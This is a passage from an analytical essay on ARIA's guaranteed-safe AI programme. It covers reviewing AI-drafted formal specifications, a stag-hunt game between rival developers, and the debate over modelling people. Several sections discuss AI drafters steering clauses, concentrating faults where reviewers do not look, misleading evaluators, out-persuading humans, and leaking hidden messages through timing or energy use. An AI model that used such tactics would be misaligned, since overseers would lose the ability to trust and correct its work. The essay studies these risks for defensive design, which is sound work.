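The best evidence for this approach is a small study of TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop. When a user asks for a program, TiCoder generates several candidates, finds inputs for which they give different results, and prompts the user to say which results are right. For example, the shared elements of the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 could be either 2 or 2, 2. The 15 professional developers in the study correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, up from 40% without it.

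The automated check that exposed the empty list works similarly. It alters a correct answer and tests whether the specification still accepts the altered version. *Spec-Harness* (2026) presents a tool that separates incorrect clauses from those that are only incomplete, so that people can tell what kind of repair each one needs.

These checks have three limits:

- Somebody has to know the right answer in each case. That is easy for a list of three numbers and hard for a year of power cuts across a country.
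- The cases may miss the fault. Agarwal and colleagues found that adding tests kept lowering the models' measured success, although by less each time, and that contestants' attacks exposed faults which the official tests missed.
- A program that looks for surprising or unpopular cases needs a human model, like the elicitors in the 2022 plan. If the drafting model chooses the cases, it can leave out the damaging ones.

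A solver with no information about people could do part of the search instead. For instance, engineers could use it to find the permitted night with the most hours without power. This doesn't require predicting anyone's reaction, but engineers have to think of the right quantity to maximise.

### Comparing two drafts

Two models could draft the specification separately, and a program could then search for cases that one draft permits and the other forbids. People would review only these disagreements, so they would have far less to read. If each draft had 200 clauses, 2% of them faulty, and the faults were independent, then on average about 8 clauses would be faulty in only one draft and 0.08 would be faulty in both. Some disagreements would reveal choices rather than faults, such as 5°C in one draft and 3°C in the other, and the resident could then choose between them herself.

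Two models trained on much the same text will not make independent mistakes, just as two predictors trained on similar recordings are likely to mispredict the same pedestrian. Ambiguous requests are a likely cause of shared mistakes. In Lahiri's example, a request to remove duplicates from a list can mean keeping one copy of each repeated number or removing all copies. A typical model keeps one copy, and a second model might well do the same.

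The nearest available figure for how often two drafts share a fault is GPT-5.3-Codex's approval of about a quarter of its own wrong specifications. If two drafts shared a quarter of their faults, comparing them would miss about one of the 4. If reviewers still caught 80% of such faults, an average of 0.2 would remain, compared with 0.8 for a single draft. Reviewers would probably catch fewer than 80%, because a clause on which both drafts agree looks safe.

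Comparing drafts therefore seems worthwhile for catching honest errors. It protects poorly against steering if both drafters are copies of the same model, because they could favour the same clause without communicating. The drafts can also be hard to compare, because rich specifications need quantifiers and recursive definitions, which Lahiri lists among the things that current tools handle badly.

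### Weaker drafting models

ARIA's 2024 design limited drafting models to roughly human level, while the 2026 thesis sets no limit. The evidence on whether a limit would reduce honest error is mixed. In Agarwal's tests, the weaker models did much worse. In Wang's tests, GPT-5.5 produced confirmed faithful specifications for 26.0% of the wrong programs and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini for 24.6%. But the researchers could not reliably classify 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 well-formed specifications, partly because the model tends to write more complex ones. A stronger drafter may therefore produce text that is harder to audit.

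A capability limit would not prevent selection effects, since Wen's models were far below human level and still learned to mislead their evaluators. It would also do little about persuasion, because ChatGPT-4o, which is far from the strongest model today, was among the AI models that beat the debaters. Limiting the drafter's communication looks more promising. The organisation could let the drafter send only the clause and a note of about 50 words, and delay each reply by a minute or two. This would remove the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, but the drafter could still influence people through the wording of the clause, as the writing assistant did.

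The note would not replace the clause either. In the comments on his 2022 post, davidad warned that reading a language model's output is no substitute for understanding the formal text, because that output is often untruthful.

### A core that people write

People could write the most important clauses themselves, such as the frequency band and a limit on anyone's total hours without power. If 20 of the 200 clauses form this core and the error and catch rates stay the same, 0.08 faults remain in the core and 0.72 elsewhere. The total is unchanged, but a fault is much less likely to be where it could do the most harm. No model that could predict the approvers would have helped write the core.

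People make mistakes in formal statements too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that 16 problems in a benchmark used since 2022 could not be proved as stated, some because of a missing bracket or the wrong function. AI can help with this. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students did 42 verification tasks, half of them with an AI tool, and succeeded much more often with the tool. The tasks included tests that passed only if the specification was right, so the students did not have to rely on their own approval. Writing the core without AI help may therefore lead to more honest errors but less exposure to selection and steering.

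The core also depends on definitions. If people write that no home may be without power for more than two hours a night, and a drafting model defines "without power" as a supply of exactly zero watts, a controller that supplies every home with one watt satisfies the clause. People would have to write the core's definitions too, and those may run to far more than 20 clauses.

### Measuring the reviewers

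One commenter on davidad's plan objected that people evaluate formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. He replied that the best formal descriptions might be surprisingly short, and that at least three people had reviewed each of the several billion lines of Google's code. Extra reviewers help much less when they all overlook the same faults. Three independent reviewers who each caught 80% of faults would leave, on average, 0.03 of the 4 faults in the example. If each reviewer instead caught 95% of obvious faults and 5% of hidden ones, still 80% overall, the three would leave 0.57, nearly all of them hidden.

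An organisation could test how well its reviewers catch faults by planting known ones in a draft. If they find 16 of 20, that is some evidence for an 80% catch rate. The estimate applies to the drafter's own faults if they resemble the planted ones, which is plausible for honest errors. It is much less plausible if the drafter was trained on the reviewers' verdicts or is optimising for approval of a particular clause, because its faults would then be concentrated where reviewers don't look.

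Ammann concedes that how much an AI can help depends on how aligned it is, so the 80% applies to the reviewers and the drafting AI together. An organisation would have to measure it again whenever it changed the drafting AI. Even a good score on planted faults could not rule out that the AI was putting its own faults where reviewers would miss them.

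## What the division of labour costs

Writing a formal model, reviewing it and testing the reviewers all take people's time, and some useful tasks do not fit this division of labour. A competitor who hands tasks directly to a frontier model saves that time and can also have the model do the tasks that do not fit.

### Which tasks fit

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives seven criteria for an early application:

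- The problem comes in many sizes, from almost trivial to one whose solution would transform the field.
- Scientists broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it in enough detail.
- Small differences in the starting conditions do not swamp the result.
- Lack of reliability is what currently keeps automation out.
- The data contain no systematic bias, or the team has a plan to stop the model from amplifying it.
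- Control at large scale would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.
- People already do the job in some approximate or costly way, so engineers can compare the new system with the old one.

None of the criteria mentions human models. The one on bias comes closest, because Dalrymple warns in a footnote that even a transparent model of crime or social outcomes can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice. But the second and third criteria exclude most problems that depend on what one particular person thinks. Dalrymple wants problems that are difficult because they have many parts, and a single person is hard to model for other reasons.

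He presents gatekeepers as a way to use AI where reliability matters, "beyond entertainment, media, advertising, and sales". He leaves out these four uses because they can tolerate mistakes, but they also depend on predicting what people will like or buy. Excluding them therefore incidentally removes a good deal of human modelling.

Ammann comes closer to a rule about people in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), where she writes that the approach suits problems less well if they depend on individuals' actions that the law of large numbers cannot average out. Suppose each of a million households has a 2% chance of running a 3-kilowatt kettle at a given moment. Together they draw about 60 megawatts, and if they act independently, the total typically varies by less than 1%. A single household draws either nothing or 3 kilowatts, so averaging does not help predict its demand.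 Averaging also fails if people act together. If the half-time whistle of a football final prompts another 100,000 households to boil a kettle, demand jumps by 300 megawatts. To predict that jump, the forecaster needs the television schedule but not a model of any particular viewer.

On this basis, the five tasks below run from the least human modelling to the most.

| Task | What the system has to represent about people | Fit |
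|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Almost nothing, because engineers specify what the chip must output for each input | Good |
| Grid dispatch | Total demand, how it responds to prices, and how bad a power cut is | Good |
| Medicine | For an insulin pump, when the patient eats. For a consultation, what she understands, fears and wants | Good for devices, poor for consultations |
| Teaching | What one pupil believes and what would change it | Poor |
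| Negotiation | What the client wants, what the opponent will accept and what the opponent expects | Poor |

The programme's lists follow a similar pattern. The 2024 thesis includes grid dispatch, medical devices and clinical trials, and Ammann's 2026 version adds processor verification and hospital triage. Neither list includes teaching or negotiation. Teaching fails the size criterion because the smallest version of the problem, one pupil, already contains most of the difficulty.

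Tasks also differ in whether anyone can undo a mistake. Ammann describes a design in which engineers prove only that the main controller keeps the system in states from which a simpler backup could restore safety, looking just a couple of steps ahead. For a grid or an insulin pump, this is much easier than proving that the main controller is always safe. It helps little with teaching or negotiation, because a pupil will not forget a false rule when the backup takes over, and a negotiator cannot withdraw an offer that the other side has accepted.

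Parts of the excluded tasks, such as teaching and negotiation, may still fit within these programmes. A checker can mark an algebra exercise, a solver can write a school's timetable, and a bargaining solver can find settlements from preferences that both sides have stated. The division of labour leaves out work that requires the system to change one person's mind, which is probably much of what makes a good teacher or negotiator valuable.

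### A safe path that rivals would follow

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that anyone would accept this trade-off. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports using AI to write verified software but calls it uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. Dalrymple's thesis offers an answer that depends more on strategy than on the merits of any single product.

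Dalrymple hoped that rival countries and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees, until those systems could defend people against rogue AI. He thought such an agreement could last if developing that defence took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems meanwhile produced more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value.

The appendix that ARIA published with the thesis backs this with a simple game. Two players each choose safe design or mainstream AI, and one of them wins the race to advanced AI. The assumptions are:

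- An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning with mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1.
- The chance of an accident is 50% with mainstream AI and 0.6% with safe design.
- The loser keeps 10% of the value if the winner used mainstream AI and at least 99% if the winner used safe design, because safe design is meant to share its benefits.
- Two players who make the same choice are equally likely to win. A safe player has a 5% chance of beating a mainstream one.

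Safe design earns only a fraction α₀ of mainstream AI's value for the first T years and all of it afterwards. With a discount factor γ of 1/1.0533 a year, taken from the US interest rate at the time, its total value as a share of mainstream AI's is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

For a successful programme, Dalrymple takes T = 10 years and α₀ = 16.9%, which gives α ≈ 0.66. If both players choose mainstream AI, each can expect 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.28. If one player chooses it alone, that player can expect 0.95 × 0.5 from winning and about 0.03 from losing to a safe rival, or 0.51 in total. The full set of payoffs to the player choosing the row is:

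| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe design** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Mainstream AI** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose safe design, neither gains by switching alone, since their payoff would fall from 0.66 to 0.51. The same is true if both choose mainstream AI, where switching alone would lower the payoff from 0.28 to 0.08. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. With these payoffs, safe design is the better choice only for a player who thinks the rival is more than about 57% likely to choose it too. Ammann argues that certificates could help, because rivals can check them without trusting each other. However, a certificate covers only the system it describes, and a rival could run another system in secret.

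By the same formulas, mutual safe design is stable if α is above about 0.51. With α₀ at 5%, the safe path can take about 14 years, so Dalrymple's round figures are slightly optimistic. It can take about 17 years with α₀ at 16.9%, and still 13 with α₀ at zero. Giving up valuable tasks during the wait therefore weakens the agreement only slightly, while extra years weaken it a lot.

That conclusion depends on safe design yielding the full value of mainstream AI after the wait. If more than about 27% of the value lay in tasks that nobody could ever certify, such as advising or teaching individuals, α would fall below the threshold even with T = 10 and α₀ = 16.9%. Excluding tasks that need detailed human models therefore matters much more if the exclusion is permanent.

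The agreement also depends heavily on two other assumptions. If the loser of a safe race kept only 10% of the value, as in a mainstream race, each player could expect about 0.36 from cooperating and 0.48 from defecting. The agreement would therefore fail unless the players shared the benefits, and a specification that served only the winner's citizens would undermine it. The 50% chance of an accident is a deliberately neutral figure, not an estimate. Players who put it at 30% would expect 0.70 from defecting and 0.66 from cooperating, so they would defect. With the other figures unchanged, the agreement needs both players to put the chance above about 34%.

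### What faster AI progress changes

Faster AI progress shortens the safe path if AI does the modelling and proving, but it shortens the human part much less. Suppose the path takes ten years, with seven for modelling and proving and three for interviews, data collection and public deliberation. If AI makes the modelling and proving ten times faster, the path still takes 3.7 years, and speeding up that work further can't bring the total below three. AI interviewers could make the human part quicker, but people adapt to a new system at their own speed, and engineers have to watch them do it.

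Other effects make the agreement harder to reach. If rapid growth pushed interest rates to 10%, waiting would be less attractive, and a safe path earning 5% would have to end within about eight years instead of 14. Cheaper and more widely available AI also adds players. If a single defector can start a race, and each of six rivals is 90% likely to cooperate, the chance that all six do is 53%, below the 57% each player needs. Dalrymple's game has only two players, so this is a rough extension, but it is consistent with the programme's decision to stop relying on an international consensus.

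In her revised thesis, Ammann argues differently about competitiveness. AI agents already produce software faster than people can check it, she writes, so society suffers security failures and misses out on useful systems that nobody dares to adopt. On this view, verification can be worthwhile even without an agreement between rivals. The argument is strongest for software, where the buyer wants a program that does exactly what its specification requires, and weaker for a chatbot or a tutor, which people may happily adopt without a guarantee.

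### Can anyone model the people?

Ammann's 2025 post mainly replies to Hatfield-Dodds's talk and to Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, and that the most serious AI threats all ultimately involve interactions with complex environments, including human bodies and minds. He thinks nobody will be able to model such environments precisely in the near future.

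Dickson's main example is a DNA sequence. He says that proving it harmless would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 simulated minutes of a deliberately minimal cell with 2 billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann replies that Dickson confuses an exact prediction with a safe bound. To show that a virus cannot infect anyone, scientists could check whether any protein it codes for can get it through a tiny patch of human cell membrane. If none can, they don't need to know how ill it would make people.

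She accepts that this check would also forbid some helpful gene therapies. Because it covers only infection, it would also miss a case Dickson mentions, in which a sequence could cause harm when someone inserts it directly into a cell's DNA. Still, her reply shows that a precise simulation of the body is not the only option.

The two also disagree about data. Dickson notes that Google scientists produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about one millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes at that rate. Ammann answers that a model needs complete starting data only if it has to predict exactly what will happen. If it only has to show that a quantity stays below a limit, the limit can be correct without being exact.

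It is hard to find a limit on human behaviour that is both true and useful. A 100-amp main fuse limits a British home to about 23 kilowatts whatever its residents decide to do, so a proof could rely on that limit without modelling their psychology. For a million homes, the limit is 23 gigawatts, far more than they ever draw together, and a grid built to supply that much would be very expensive. A commenter on Ammann's post calls the claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible "risible".

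Human minds are harder still to model. Dickson considers proving that a chatbot's answer will not misinform anyone. The developers could not know whose mind to model, because the user might put the answer in a speech or email it to a stranger. They would also struggle to define misinformation, since a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people. Ammann offers no bound for this case and agrees that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

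Another commenter asked her how anyone would construct a sound bound on human psychology, and what fraction of economically valuable work formal verification could cover. Her post does not give a fraction. A third reader found a possible answer to the first question in her discussion of hidden messages. She wants a proof that the solver's answer is both correct and unique. The solver can then only give that answer or decline, so it can send at most one bit per use. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, engineers could instead limit how much information the solver's choice of answer can carry.

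The reader suggests assuming that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than N bits and limiting the number of uses accordingly. The only psychological assumption in this bound is the number N. But the reader points out that nobody knows a safe value for N, that a thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand in a year, and that the solver could also send information through its timing or energy use. The bound also severely restricts which tasks the solver can do, because a lesson or a letter of advice has no unique correct wording.

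Dickson and Ammann also differ on how much AI will help. Dickson accepts that AI is getting better at proofs but says modelling and specification are the hardest work. Experts have already put millions of hours into these problems, and he doubts that more hours from expert-level AI would transform them. Ammann expects AI assistants to propose parts of a model, edit it and find counterexamples. She does not want to automate the work completely, though, because a mistaken or misaligned assistant could then put its own errors into the model. Her plan therefore always needs human experts who understand what they approve.

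Ammann and Dickson are closer on individual people than their titles suggest. They disagree mostly about whether guarantees that leave people out are worth having. Ammann argues that securing software, power grids and DNA synthesis would protect society from many attackers without modelling any of them. Dickson thinks the worst threats will still pass through people. The commenter who mocked the bounds adds that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. That complaint has some force where people are concerned. Ammann lists an AI's ability to "model and exploit human psychology" among the reasons why direct contact with it may become unsafe. Her remedy is to reduce the contact, which also means giving up the uses that depend on it.

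### What the funded projects have measured

None of ARIA's application teams appears to have published a measured comparison with an existing system by October 2026, so nobody can yet say how much a guarantee reduces performance. Under its 2024 thesis, the programme planned such a test, in which its machine-learning organisation would train a controller for a complex system, with verified bounds, that beat uncertified controllers in simulation. The programme later cancelled that organisation.

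The most detailed account of a funded application concerns medicine supply chains. According to ARIA, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test systems. ARIA gives no figures for cost savings, delivery times or the hours spent on modelling.

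If each interview took four hours, including preparation and notes, 80 interviews would take one person about two months, far less than the many person-years it took to verify the seL4 kernel. Asking people how they work may therefore take much less work than proving things about the result. But the interviews covered needs and processes, not how much risk of a shortage patients or hospitals would accept, which is the kind of question that makes elicitation difficult.

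Comparable projects measure other things. Ammann notes that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in about a year, but the benchmark tests proving, not modelling. She also cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that was trained entirely in simulation and can beat most people. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. This rough model was good enough for the robot to play well, but it had no certified limit on its error.

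Ammann expects the cost to fall over time because one world model and specification can serve many generations of AI. Reuse works better for the parts of a model that describe machines than for those that describe people. Suppose a world model costs £10 million, including £2 million for the part that describes people, and engineers use it for five successive controllers. If the whole model lasts, it costs £2 million per controller. If each new controller changes how people behave, so that engineers have to redo the human part every time, it costs £3.6 million per controller.

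The 2026 thesis allows for systems with more people in them, including triage and models of whole economies. For scientific models with uncertain causes, Ammann suggests verifying that the model is consistent rather than correct, which would take less work but give a weaker guarantee. She has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year. Without one, the first measured results will probably come from cybersecurity, where the world model needs to include the fewest people.
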